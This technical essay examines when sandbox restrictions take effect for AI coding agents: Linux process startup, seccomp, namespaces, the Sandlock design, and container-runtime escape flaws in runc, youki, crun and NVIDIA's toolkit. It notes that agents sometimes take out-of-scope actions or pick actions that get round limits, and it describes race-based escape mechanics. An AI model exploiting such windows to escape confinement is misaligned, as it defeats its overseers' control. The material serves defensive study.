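# Startup and enrollment windows in the confinement of AI agents

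## What confinement is and when it takes effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Coding agents act mostly through shell commands that install packages, edit files and run tests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes assistants that routinely run code no human has reviewed, including scripts from package registries and plugins from third-party marketplaces, on machines that also hold a developer's SSH keys and source trees. The usual precaution is confinement, in which the operating system or a hypervisor limits what a running program can do. Confinement can restrict the files a program opens, the network addresses it contacts and the kernel functions it calls.

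Each of these limits takes effect at a particular moment, and until then the program has whatever access its launcher had. This delay comes from how the operating system starts a program. Linux matters most here because most agent sandboxes run on it.

### How Linux starts a program

A program can compute on its own memory freely, but to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". System calls are therefore an obvious place to limit what a program can do.

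Starting a program normally takes two system calls. The first, fork, copies the calling process (a running program together with its memory and permissions). According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, parent and child then have separate memories with the same contents, and the child inherits copies of the parent's open file descriptors, the numbered handles through which a process uses files and connections it has already opened. The second call, exec, replaces the child's copied code and data with a new program. The process keeps its ID number and its other attributes, apart from a fixed list of exceptions such as memory mappings and timers. The Linux man-pages' *execve* therefore calls it "highly misleading" to describe this step as executing a new process, as people often do.

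Between fork and exec, the child process still runs the launcher's trusted code, and the launcher can use that interval to restrict the child. The restrictions survive exec, so they apply to the untrusted program from its first instruction. Timing is a problem only for limits that the launcher cannot apply in that interval or that someone chose to apply later.

Exec also keeps file descriptors open unless the launcher has marked them to close, so an untrusted program can start with a working handle to something its policy forbids. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a now-patched escape from runc, the program that starts many containers, that was caused by a leaked descriptor. Exec can also raise privileges, because some program files are marked to run with their owner's identity. The per-thread Linux setting no_new_privs makes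 the kernel ignore that mark.

### The building blocks

A namespace gives a group of processes what looks like their own copy of a system-wide resource. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process IDs, mount points, network devices and user IDs. Containers rely on namespaces. A process can enter a new namespace when it is created or, for most types, move into one later. But a process can never change its own process-ID namespace, and a request to move affects only the children it creates afterwards. A launcher therefore cannot apply every kind of isolation to a process that is already running.

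Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and similar resources a collection of processes can use together, according to the Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)*. Unix traditionally let the superuser, root, bypass all the kernel's permission checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has split root's powers into capabilities, which a program can switch on and off separately. Each thread (a strand of execution within a process) has its own capabilities, according to the Linux man-pages, so dropping one in one thread does not drop it in the others.

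Seccomp filters system calls with a small program that receives each call's number and arguments. The filter cannot follow pointers, so when an argument is the memory address of a file name, the filter receives only the address. This limitation is deliberate because the text at that address could change after the filter had approved it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Filtering reduces the amount of kernel code that a program can reach, and sandbox developers have to supply the rest of the sandbox.

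Linux security modules (LSMs), such as SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock, work deeper in the kernel. The kernel calls their hook functions at critical points in its own code, where a module can block the operation. The framework provides only the hooks and, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Modules*, adds no security without a module and a policy. eBPF programs are small pieces of code that the kernel verifies and then runs at chosen events to watch or block operations. An operator can load one into a running kernel at any time, so its policy may take effect long after the programs it watches have started.

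A virtual machine, as *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used the term, is a simulated processor with its own memory, input and output channels, and permanent storage isolated from other users. A modern hypervisor gives each guest such a machine with its own kernel. The boundary lies outside that kernel, so a program that takes over the kernel is still confined. One drawback is startup time. Wang and Zheng report about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine, and about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container running without root, compared with 6 milliseconds for their own process sandbox. They still recommend small virtual machines where mutually hostile users share hardware.

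### From model output to a confined command

A language model produces only text. The software around it, often called the harness, picks out the parts of that text that request an action and turns them into commands. If the harness simply forks and execs a command, the command has all the access that the harness has.

Sandlock, the sandbox that Wang and Zheng built, applies confinement between fork and exec. After the harness forks, the child puts itself under Landlock rules that fix which paths it may read and write and which network ports it may use. It then installs a seccomp filter, which blocks some system calls outright and routes others to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox that decides on each one individually. The child waits to exec until the parent signals that the supervisor is attached, so none of the model's command runs unsupervised. If the kernel is too old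 to support the Landlock rules, Sandlock does not start. The procedure adds about 5 milliseconds.

Wang and Zheng tested the result with ten allow-or-deny checks, and all ten matched the policy. The checks cover reads, writes, connections and resource caps under a policy already in force. They do not test the startup order, so the argument for that order depends on the design.

Sandlock also has a mode in which an agent's runtime confines itself after it has started, so the runtime's own startup code runs unconfined by design. Wang and Zheng count the runtime as trusted, and under that assumption the unconfined startup doesn't reduce security. The assumption is weaker if startup involves reading configuration or running code from a project that a stranger wrote. Rashidi describes two patched flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could be exploited before the user had decided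 whether to trust a project.

An agent's policy may also need to change partway through a job. For example, installing dependencies requires network access, but the tests that follow should run without it. A single session can therefore have several moments when a restriction takes effect, and each requires a separate account of what was running just before it.

### The reference monitor as a claim about time

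The principle behind this worry is older than Linux. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances might safely share one computer. The report's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

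- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson reasoned from the requirement of constant invocation that if a system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to test. The same reasoning applies directly to startup. Anderson's example was the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program depended on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirement, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

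The rule also applies to a program that starts before its policy takes effect, because the system has suspended checking for that program in the interval. A launcher's short, reviewed code can reasonably count as security apparatus. But if the code is a script that a model wrote a second ago, the design has made that script a trusted component, presumably unintentionally.

Saltzer and Schroeder made the time element explicit. Their principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", and they apply it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal operation. They also distrusted remembered checks. If a system saves the result of a check to gain speed, and the authority then changes, it has to update the saved result. They saw no painless way to handle a file that is in use when its owner withdraws permission: letting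 the user finish may be unacceptable, and cutting the user off may be severely disruptive. (Their own use of "confinement" was narrower than today's. It meant letting a borrowed program use data while making sure the program could not release it.)

One of their examples shows how a processor can satisfy the principle at every moment. The processor has a privileged state in which a program may change the limits on memory access. A user's program can switch that state on only through an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point, so the user's code never runs with the privilege on.

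Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, bears on what happens when a policy is late. Under it, a program starts with no access and gains only what the rules grant, so a missing rule breaks the program and somebody notices. This default-deny design is now said to fail closed. If a program instead starts with full access and the rules take some of it away, the design fails open, and a missing or late rule has no visible effect. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a late policy is a reason to examine a design, and the examination may find that nothing untrusted could run before the policy takes effect.

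### Windows, races and standing gaps

Let t0 be the moment untrusted code executes its first instruction, and t1 the moment its policy is in force. The length of the window is

W = max(0, t1 − t0).

As an invented example, suppose the untrusted program starts 50 milliseconds after the launch request and makes ten system calls per millisecond, and the policy comes into force at 250 milliseconds. W is then 200 milliseconds, and 2,000 calls escape the policy. If the policy comes into force at 70 milliseconds instead, only 200 calls escape. With the original policy, holding the program back until 250 milliseconds cuts the number to zero but delays the program by 200 milliseconds. If the policy is ready at 40 milliseconds, t1 − t0 is −10 and W is zero, and having it ready even earlier makes no difference.

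The startup window is the time between untrusted code running its first instruction and its restrictions taking effect. Its length can differ between restrictions. For example, if a program starts at 50 milliseconds, its file rules take effect at 40 milliseconds and its network rules at 250 milliseconds, it has no window for files and a 200-millisecond window for the network.

An enrollment window is the time during which a process, container or machine is running but does not yet belong to the set that a policy covers. The policy may already have covered everything else for months. For example, if a firewall applies its rules to a list of known machines, the rules do not apply to a new machine until someone or something adds it to the list. On the timeline, t1 is then the moment of enrollment, regardless of when the policy was loaded. The window may open before t0 if the machine sits idle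 for a while, but untrusted code can use only the part after t0.

In a check-use race, usually abbreviated TOCTOU (time of check to time of use), something changes after it is checked but before it is used. This can happen even when W is zero and the policy is in force throughout. Wang and Zheng describe a case that any supervisor has to handle. The supervisor reads an argument from the confined program's memory, approves it and lets the call continue. The kernel then reads the same memory again, but another thread may have changed it in the meantime. The relevant interval runs from check to use, and it can recur with every call while the program runs.

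A standing gap is a hole in confinement that is always open, so t1 never comes for the resource it exposes. Wang and Zheng mention one in network allowlists that work by address and port, where a program allowed to reach a legitimate service can also reach an attacker's endpoint behind the same address. Starting such a policy earlier would not help, because it has no rule that would close the hole.

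W measures how long the exposure lasts, but the effects of the exposure can last longer. A file descriptor that a program opens during a startup window stays open after the window ends, and if the system checks permission only at opening, the program can keep using it. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this reliance on a remembered check.

### Faults, planted code and deliberate action

All of this applies whatever the reason for the code's behavior, but the risk depends on that reason. Faulty code does damage by accident, as when a generated build script deletes the wrong directory. An outsider can also plant code designed to do damage, or get the same effect through the model's own commands by using prompt injection. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page, file or tool output redirect the model. Finally, the model may select an action because it gets round a limit, without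 an outsider telling it to.

Anderson similarly distinguished accidental spillage, trap doors planted in the operating system, and malicious users with legitimate access. He complained in 1972 that designers had presumed a benign environment and planned only for accidents, so their controls were good for little except containing errors.

A mechanism can be adequate against buggy code but inadequate against hostile code. Sandlock's supervisor caps memory by counting what a program requests through certain system calls, but this misses some memory growth. Wang and Zheng consider the cap sufficient for trusted but buggy code and recommend cgroups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust memory. Their supervisor can also detect a command by its name and tighten the policy, but they do not treat the name as a boundary because hostile code can rename the tool.

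An agent can do more than its user asked without being broken or hostile in the ordinary sense. Rashidi cites a measurement of agents taking benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. These rates measure how often agents exceed a task's scope, not how often they try to get around confinement. Still, unrequested actions are common enough to plan for, even when nobody has planted instructions for the agent to find.

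A harmful action caused by a fault falls inside a window only by coincidence, so, other things equal, a window a tenth as long will contain about a tenth as many of these actions. But planted code can take the harmful action in its first instruction.

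## How containers are restricted, and the races in doing it

Container runtimes finish applying restrictions before they start the program, so planted code has no chance to run before it is confined. A container is an ordinary group of Linux processes that the kernel confines with namespaces, cgroups, reduced capabilities, a security label and a seccomp filter. Tools such as Docker specify the container's configuration, and a low-level runtime sets it up on the host. The best-known runtime is runc. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the container manager Kubernetes, describes it as the default under Docker, Podman and Kubernetes. Crun, written in C, and youki, written in Rust, do the same job.

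The startup window for the container's own program is therefore normally zero. Most of the published flaws in these runtimes involve code in other containers instead. While the runtime is building one container, code in another may already be running and can sometimes change the files the runtime is handling.

### The start sequence

Runc usually runs as root on the host. It reads a configuration that lists the new container's mounts, limits and program, then starts a child process that restricts itself step by step. The order varies a little between runtimes and versions, but it is roughly this:

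1. The child enters new namespaces, and the parent puts it in a cgroup.
2. The child assembles the file system. The base is an image, a packaged directory tree that somebody built earlier. The child adds volumes, which are directories from outside the image that several containers can share, and procfs, the virtual file system through which Linux publishes process information and accepts kernel settings.
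3. It makes the assembled tree its root directory. From then on it cannot reach the host's other files by name.
4. It hides sensitive kernel files.
5. It sets the label by which SELinux or AppArmor will recognize the program.
6. It switches to the configured user and gives up the capabilities that the program should not have.
7. It installs the seccomp filter, which comes late because the earlier steps need system calls that the filter may block. (If no_new_privs is off, the kernel accepts a filter only from a privileged process, so runc has to install it before step 6.)
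8. It calls exec, and the program runs its first instruction.

Step 4 exists because some procfs files describe or control the whole machine, and the kernel has no separate version for each container. The runtime masks each of these files by placing a mount on top of it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9493-H29P-RFM2* (2025), a copy of one of runc's advisories, masking mainly protects against privileged users in containers that have no user namespace. In such a container, root has the same user ID as root on the host.

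Runc also uses procfs in step 5, where it writes the label to a procfs file that belongs to the process. The kernel applies the label at exec. If the write ends up somewhere else, the program starts without its label.

### Why file names are a problem for a runtime

To mount, write or delete something, a program normally gives the kernel a path, which the kernel follows one directory at a time. Any part of the path may be a symbolic link, a file that redirects the lookup to another path. The same path can therefore lead to a different object a millisecond later if someone with write access replaces a directory with a link.

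This is harmless when the person who changes the link has the same privileges as the program that follows it. However, a runtime such as runc acts with root privileges on a directory tree that may come from an untrusted source. If a changed link redirects its lookup, runc can mount or modify a file that whoever built the image could not have accessed directly.

When a new container shares no volume with a running one, the image's files don't change while runc works on them. The image's author can plant a link beforehand, but a correct check will find it. If the containers do share a volume, code in the running container can rearrange the volume after runc has checked a path and before runc uses it. Checking the path more carefully doesn't help, because the path can still change after the check.

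Container runtimes have had flaws of this kind that an attacker could exploit with only a prepared image, and others that also required code running alongside the container at the right moment.

### A process that joined before it was confined

The oldest case here, CVE-2016-9962, comes closest to a true startup window. (CVE numbers identify flaws in a public register.) Besides starting containers, runc can add a process to a running container, for instance so that an administrator can open a shell in it. The new process enters the container's namespaces and then finishes setting itself up. As Prpič reported in *Bug 1409531 (CVE-2016-9962)* (2017), the container's main process, if it ran as root, could trace the new process during that interval. Tracing is the kernel facility that debuggers use to inspect and control another process, and here it gave access to the new process's open file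 descriptors. This could allow the main process to escape the container, or to change runc's state before the new process was fully inside. NVD's *CVE-2016-9962 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, has the same description.

The interval was unsafe, even though the half-confined process was still running runc's trusted code, because hostile code already running in the same container could get at the process. When a process joins a running container, the launcher therefore has to keep untrusted code out of it and also keep it out of reach of the processes already there until the preparation is complete.

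Trevor Jay, who handled the bug at Red Hat, wrote in January 2017 that it was extremely difficult to exploit on standard Red Hat and Fedora systems, partly because Docker withheld the tracing capability by default. In June 2020 Jason Shepherd raised Red Hat's severity rating because an attacker did not need that capability after all. Jay's other reason still applied. SELinux's default policy prevents a container process from using host files even when it gets hold of an open descriptor to them. Docker 1.12.6 contains the fix.

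### Lost labels and a misplaced mount

In 2019 researchers found two ways to make a container start without its proper label. The first, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-16884*, affected runc up to version 1.0.0-rc8. Runc checked mount targets incorrectly, so a malicious image could bypass AppArmor by mounting something over a procfs directory, without having to win a race. Red Hat says systems using SELinux were also affected.

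The second, CVE-2019-19921, did involve a race. The security firm Cure53 found it while auditing runc. According to CIRCL's *ghsa-fh74-hm69-rqjw* (2021), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, an attacker needed control of two containers that shared a volume, and could then make runc misapply the label and fail to mask sensitive procfs files. Runc wrote the label to an ordinary file, where it had no effect. The write succeeded, so runc got no error and the container started as usual. A label is a restriction that the runtime adds to a program, so the program runs normally without it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for starting from no access to avoid this sort of silent failure.

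The repair made runc verify that the file receiving the label belonged to procfs. The maintainers called it a hot-fix and acknowledged known ways around it. They asked operators to keep untrusted users from configuring mounts. They thought the order in which Docker makes its mounts protected it from the attack, but warned people not to depend on this.

*CVE-2021-30465* (Sarai, 2021), written by a runc maintainer, described a race in which a running container changed a shared volume after runc had checked where to mount something for a new container. Runc then made the mount outside the new container's directory tree. One misplaced mount was harmless by itself because it existed only in the new container's mount namespace. An escape also required further mounts in the same configuration, and the way Kubernetes managed volumes could provide them.

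The attack required a configuration that Sarai described as slightly peculiar, though it did not look malicious, so an operator reviewing configurations by eye could easily have approved it. There was no workaround. SELinux, AppArmor and user namespaces limited the damage but did not block the attack. Version 1.0.0-rc95 of runc fixed the flaw.

### The three flaws of November 2025

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three more flaws on 5 November 2025. Each can lead to a full escape from the container and has a severity score of 7.3 out of 10.

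CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in the masking step, in which runc hid a file by mounting the container's own null device over it. The null device is a special file that discards whatever is written to it and has nothing to read. OSV's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) records that runc did not sufficiently verify that the object of that name in the container was the real device. If a link replaced the device, runc could make a different procfs file writable, and some of those files act on the whole host. During work on the repair, Li Fubang found a simpler variant in which the null device was missing, and runc deliberately ignored the error and left the sensitive file uncovered. This variant leaks information about the host, which Sarai considered slightly less serious.

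CVE-2025-52565 is nearly the same mistake in another place. When runc gives a container a console, it mounts a terminal device over the console file, but it did not make sure that the terminal was genuine. Both flaws occur after step 3, when the child has already changed its root directory, so neither can directly expose the host's ordinary files. The danger comes from kernel files that exist inside the container but affect the host.

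CVE-2025-52881 is a follow-up to the label race of 2019. The hot-fix for that race made runc check that it was writing the label to a procfs file, but not that it was the right one. Some procfs files accept this kind of write and ignore it, so the label could still go unapplied. According to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), the program then keeps runc's own label, which on most AppArmor systems means it has no AppArmor confinement. An attacker could also redirect runc's other writes to procfs, including those that change kernel settings. In the worst case, runc would use its own privileges to change a setting that crashed the host or let the attacker escape the container.

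The maintainers had described such attacks in conference talks as future work, and were preparing a much fuller fix when two researchers independently reported the flaw. By then, the partial fix had been in use for more than five years.

All three flaws require a container with a custom mount configuration. A Dockerfile, the file of instructions from which Docker builds an image, can specify custom mounts. The maintainers confirmed that an ordinary Dockerfile build was enough for CVE-2025-52881, because Docker's builder can run several containers in parallel with shared mounts. An operator who chooses the mounts and uses only trusted images is not affected, but an agent that builds images from a stranger's repository may be, even if its operator never let it configure a mount on the host.

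The 7.3 score was calculated for runc itself. Sarai expected a much higher score from the same analysis of a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes. According to CNCF, an escape in Kubernetes could give the attacker control of every other workload on the same machine, and possibly of the whole cluster.

Other container runtimes had flaws similar to runc's. Youki checked for links in place of the null device, but, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62161* (2025), it did not verify that the device was genuine, and it left a time gap between the check and the mount. Its handling of AppArmor labels also allowed writes to be redirected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62596* (2025) lists this flaw at 7.3 on the newest version of the severity scale and 10.0 on the previous one, so comparing scores across versions can mislead. Youki is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, but these were logic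 errors, which Sarai called very easy to make. Crun's developers were also preparing patches for similar flaws.

LXC, an older container system, was probably not affected by the redirected writes because it uses the host's procfs for these operations. Runc uses the container's procfs to avoid attacks like CVE-2016-9962, according to OSV. This precaution against exposing a partly confined process made runc depend on files that a container could influence.

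### What user namespaces change

A user namespace maps the user IDs inside a container to different IDs on the host. Root inside the container can then be an account with no special rights outside it. The procfs files that control the host belong to the host's root, so file permissions stop the container from writing to them even if runc exposes them by mistake. Sarai listed this as a mitigation for the masking and console flaws, provided the host's root user is not mapped into the container. Running the program as a non-root user who cannot regain root also works, for the same reason.

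Security labels gave less consistent protection. The default AppArmor profile in Docker and Podman blocks the unexpected writes in the masking flaw but allows access to the console. SELinux does the reverse, because runc relabels the masking mount so that the container may use it but does not relabel the console mount. CVE-2025-52881 could remove the label first, so neither system was dependable on a machine with all three flaws.

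The damage CVE-2025-52881 can do depends on runc's own privileges, because runc performs the harmful write. The mitigation is to run runc as an ordinary user, an arrangement called rootless containers. According to OSV, this entirely prevents the privilege escalation, because runc then lacks permission to write to the dangerous files. Most AppArmor and SELinux profiles allow runc to write to those files, so they offer little protection against the redirected writes.

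LXC's developers go further and regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure, so they do not treat escapes from one as security bugs. Sarai called that policy understandable. The history of runc gives it some support, since in 2021 its maintainers also recommended user namespaces above other hardening because they could "massively restrict" what an escaped process could do. A user namespace does not remove the race, but an attacker who wins it usually gains much less.

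### Checking the object instead of its name

The old code checked a path, then passed the same path to the kernel again to act on it. With the November fix, runc opens the object once and gets a file descriptor, which keeps referring to that object even if another container changes the name. Runc can then use the descriptor to check with the kernel what it has opened, for example whether it is the real null device, and to carry out the mount or write.

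Polatel (2025), in *Re*, a reply to the advisory, described a similar precaution in the sandbox syd. Syd opens the null device once at startup, without following links, and exits if the object isn't the expected device. Polatel asked whether this protected syd's container runtime from the masking flaw. The check at least stops syd when the device is missing or false, whereas runc had continued without the mask.

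Fixing runc took more than 20 patches and substantial work on a separate library for safe path handling. The fixes overlapped so much that the maintainers did not separate them by flaw, and they advised users to install the new releases instead of applying individual patches. Runc 1.1 and earlier received no patches because the project no longer supported those versions.

Safe lookup also made some container starts fail. Runc uses a Linux system call, openat2, that can restrict a path lookup to a chosen directory. If the path goes up to a parent directory while another process is renaming or mounting something, the kernel may return an error meaning that the caller should try again. An attacker can cause this error, but so can normal activity on a busy machine. Retrying forever would let a hostile container block the start, so the first version of the repair tried up to 32 times, then refused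 to start the container and gave an error about a possible attack. Some vendors soon saw this second error on systems that were busy but not under attack.

Sarai put the worst-case failure rate at around 3%, from a test with aggressive rename loops on all 16 cores of a laptop, and expected production systems to do better. A rough calculation shows how harsh that test was. Suppose the 3% applies to a single lookup, and each attempt fails independently with probability p. Then

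p³² = 0.03, so p ≈ 0.90.

Nine attempts in ten would have had to fail. Under the same assumptions, 64 attempts would reduce the failure rate to 0.03², or about 0.09%. Real attempts a few microseconds apart are probably not independent, because one burst of renaming can make many in a row fail, so adding attempts may help less than this suggests.

The later fix raised the count and added retries up to a time limit. Sarai then ran more than 50,000 tests in a tight loop without seeing the error. If the runs were independent, the true error rate on that machine could still be as high as about 0.006% (at 95% confidence), roughly 500 times lower than before. Some vendors reported a rate of effectively zero after three or four days of heavy load.

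The update also caused smaller problems. The stricter code at first rejected images in which a mount target was a link to a file that did not exist. Such images are very rare, but more than one distributor complained, and a second patch allowed them again. A developer tool that shared the host's whole device directory with a container could also get permission errors under rootless containers, for reasons Sarai had not yet worked out. These problems did not reopen the flaws, but any one of them could tempt an operator to put off the update.

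### The GPU toolkit

Containers that use NVIDIA GPUs, as many AI workloads do, need driver files and libraries that match the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds these during container setup. It is another privileged program that handles paths in someone else's image, and the fixes to runc do not cover it.

OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) records a time-of-check to time-of-use race in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to version 1.16.1, with a severity score of 8.3. In the default configuration, a specially made container image could gain access to the host's file system. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told users to update in *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), which also covers NVIDIA's GPU Operator, a tool for managing GPU software on Kubernetes clusters.

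Lei Wang of Huawei, who also reported the masking flaw in runc, found a way around the first repair. Yupeng (2025) explained in *CVE-2025-23359* that the toolkit took some compatibility libraries from inside the container and mounted them into the container's standard library directories. The first repair restricted such mounts when their source was a link, but an attacker could still use shared volumes and a race to get past the restriction. The toolkit could then mount a host directory into the container. The mount was read-only, but Yupeng still considered it a possible route to an escape.

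This is the same weakness as in runc's 2019 hot-fix, because the repair added a condition to a check but the object could still change afterwards. NVIDIA's second repair removed the operation instead. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), which holds NVIDIA's own record, the toolkit by default no longer mounts those libraries from the container. Some applications depended on the old behavior, so NVIDIA added a setting that restores it and warned that using it removes the protection. Neither race affects installations that use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard format for describing the devices and files that a container needs.

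### Flaws disclosed in 2026

On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another check-use race in the toolkit, CVE-2026-24260 (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-24260*, 2026). NVIDIA's description gives the type of flaw and its possible effects but not the operation involved, so it is unclear whether this race is related to the earlier two. Its severity score is 8.5. The 2024 and 2025 races required someone to run a malicious image. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the new one requires low privileges but no action by another person. Red Hat lists no practical mitigation other than updating.

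The runc flaw of 2026 was much milder and did not involve a race. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) traces it to the code that sets up the container's device directory. That code still used plain paths, so an image that replaced the directory with a link could make runc delete a file with one particular name on the host, or create a few links there with fixed names and targets. Because the attacker could not choose the names or contents, the severity score was only 3.3, and the maintainers released the fix without an embargo. Docker users were safe because Docker puts a read-only layer over the malicious link, which Podman and containerd do not do. A user namespace would in practice limit the damage to directories that anyone can write to.

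The maintainers had audited runc for misdirected writes in November, but this flaw involved deletions and new links. The fix again uses file descriptors. Several people reported the flaw separately, so researchers are evidently still examining this kind of code. OSV's *CVE-2026-47766* (2026) describes a similar flaw in crun, which opened the device directory without refusing links.

| Flaw | Software | Fixed versions | Source |
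|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881 | runc | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | Sarai |
| CVE-2026-41579 | runc | 1.3.6, 1.4.3, 1.5.0-rc.3 | Sarai |
| CVE-2025-62596 | youki | 0.5.7 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-47766 | crun | 1.28 | OSV |
| CVE-2025-23359 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1.17.4 | Yupeng |
| CVE-2026-24260 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1.19.1 | Red Hat |

A machine with runc 1.2.8 thus has the November 2025 repairs but not the one from June 2026. Version numbers are a less reliable guide on Linux distributions, which often add security fixes to an older release without changing its main number. Distributions can also be slow to provide fixes. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), last updated on 1 July, still marked the runc packages in its supported releases as needing evaluation, more than two weeks after the fix came out. That is understandable for a flaw with a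 score of 3.3. The first NVIDIA race became public in September 2024, but Tenable's *SUSE SLES15 / openSUSE 15 Security Update* lists its fix in a SUSE package update from 2026, a delay that is harder to excuse. A machine that waits for its distributor's package can therefore stay exposed for more than a year, even though the race itself may last well under a second.

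## Seccomp filters and decisions made outside the kernel

Runc usually installs the seccomp filter last, just before it starts the container's program. Lightweight agent sandboxes, which confine a command without building a container, depend on seccomp even more. A filter can be in force before the untrusted program's first instruction, and its own checks are not open to a check-use race. However, a filter receives little information about each call. Designers who want rules about particular files or network addresses often pass the decision to a supervisor outside the kernel, which reintroduces the race.

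### What a filter sees and returns

A filter is a short program that the kernel runs each time a filtered thread makes a system call. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives a read-only record of the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw 64-bit values. The filter needs to check the architecture because some processors support more than one system-call convention, and the same number can mean a different call in each. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls omitting this check the "biggest pitfall" in using filters.

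The filter then returns one of eight verdicts, listed here from most to least severe: kill the process, kill the thread, send the thread a signal, return an error, refer the call to a supervisor, refer it to a tracer, log the call and run it, or run it without logging. When a thread has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the most severe verdict. So if one filter allows the calls in A and another allows those in B, the thread can make only the calls in A ∩ B, and adding another filter cannot restore the rest.

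Seccomp has no operation for removing a filter. A child process inherits its parent's filters and exec preserves them, so a confined program cannot remove a filter by starting another program. If a filter returns a verdict that the kernel doesn't recognize, current kernels fail closed by killing the process.

The manual page strongly recommends that a filter list the calls it allows instead of those it forbids. A list of forbidden calls goes out of date whenever the kernel gains a dangerous new one, and a program can often express a forbidden value in another form. Some calls also use only the lower half of a 64-bit argument, while the filter receives all of it, so the filter and the kernel can interpret the same argument differently even if it doesn't change between the check and the call. Installing the filter earlier would not fix mistakes like these, which leave a gap for as long as the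 filter is in place.

An unprivileged thread can install a filter only if it has no_new_privs set, which stops exec from raising privileges. Without this rule, a user could use a filter to attack a privileged program, because a filter can make a system call return success without running it. For example, if a program starts as root and then tries to switch to an ordinary user, the filter could make the switch appear to succeed, and the program would do the rest of its work as root. With no_new_privs set, exec does not give the program root privileges.

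### Why a filter cannot judge a file name

A seccomp filter receives the address of a file name but cannot read the text stored there. The Linux kernel documentation counts this as protection because it makes time-of-check-to-time-of-use attacks impossible, which are common against other tools that intercept system calls. In these attacks, a program changes data in its memory after the check but before the call uses it. The program cannot change the raw values that the filter checks, because the kernel has already saved them when the filter runs.

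A seccomp filter can refer a system call to a tracer, which may replace it with a different call. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel did not run the filters again on the replacement, so sandboxes had to be extremely careful about allowing any tracing, even of one confined process by another. The Linux man-pages limit this warning to those older kernels, but the kernel documentation still gives it without a version number.

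This protection also prevents a filter from applying different rules to different files. The filter can block opening files altogether, but it cannot allow access to a project directory while blocking the directory that holds the user's SSH keys. It also cannot filter network connections by destination, because programs pass the destination through a pointer too. Rules that depend on the file or destination need another mechanism, such as an LSM.

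Newer system calls can make the problem worse. The older call for creating a process, clone, passes its options as a raw value, so a filter can refuse the options that create new namespaces. Its successor, clone3, puts them in a structure in memory that a filter can't read, so a filter alone has to allow all clone3 calls or block them all. The sandbox syd has to prevent confined programs from creating namespaces. *clone3() + seccomp = bad* (alip, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, explains that if syd reads the structure, finds it harmless and lets the call go ahead, another thread can change the options before the kernel reads them.

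### When a filter takes effect

A filter applies to every system call that a thread makes after installing it. Files that are already open stay usable, because a rule against opening files does not apply to later reads, which identify the file to the filter only by a descriptor number.

Seccomp's strict mode relies on file descriptors opened before the restriction starts, because it then allows a thread only to read, write, exit and return from a signal handler. The manual page suggests this mode for number-crunching programs that run untrusted bytecode, perhaps read from a pipe or socket, which must already be open. The open descriptors are nearly all the access the thread has left, so it matters a great deal if the launcher forgot to close one.

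Each thread has its own filters, and by default a new filter covers only the thread that installs it and any threads or processes that thread later creates. The program's other threads run without it but share memory with the confined thread, so code in the confined thread can change data that they act on. This is a standing gap because those other threads never reach t1.

A program can close the gap with a flag called TSYNC, which makes the kernel give all the process's threads the same filters in one operation. This fails if another thread is in strict mode or has added a filter of its own. The kernel then installs nothing and returns the ID of a thread that it could not synchronize. Installing nothing is safer than covering only some threads, but a thread ID is a positive number, so code that checks only for the usual −1 would miss the failure and continue unconfined.

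A launcher that installs the filter between fork and exec mostly avoids this problem, because fork copies only the calling thread. An agent runtime that confines itself after starting is at greater risk, because it may already have background threads.

### How startup calls loosen a filter

A filter installed before exec must allow exec itself and the calls the new program makes as it starts up, which normally involves loading shared libraries, reserving memory and reading configuration files. If S is the set of calls that startup needs and R is the set that the program's real work needs, the filter has to allow S ∪ R. After startup, the program can still make the calls in S \ R for as long as it runs, though it no longer needs them.

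Suppose a program only reads numbers from a pipe and writes back their sum. It needs no files for this work, but it opens shared libraries when it starts. The filter must therefore allow the program to open files, and because it cannot inspect file names, it cannot limit this permission to the libraries.

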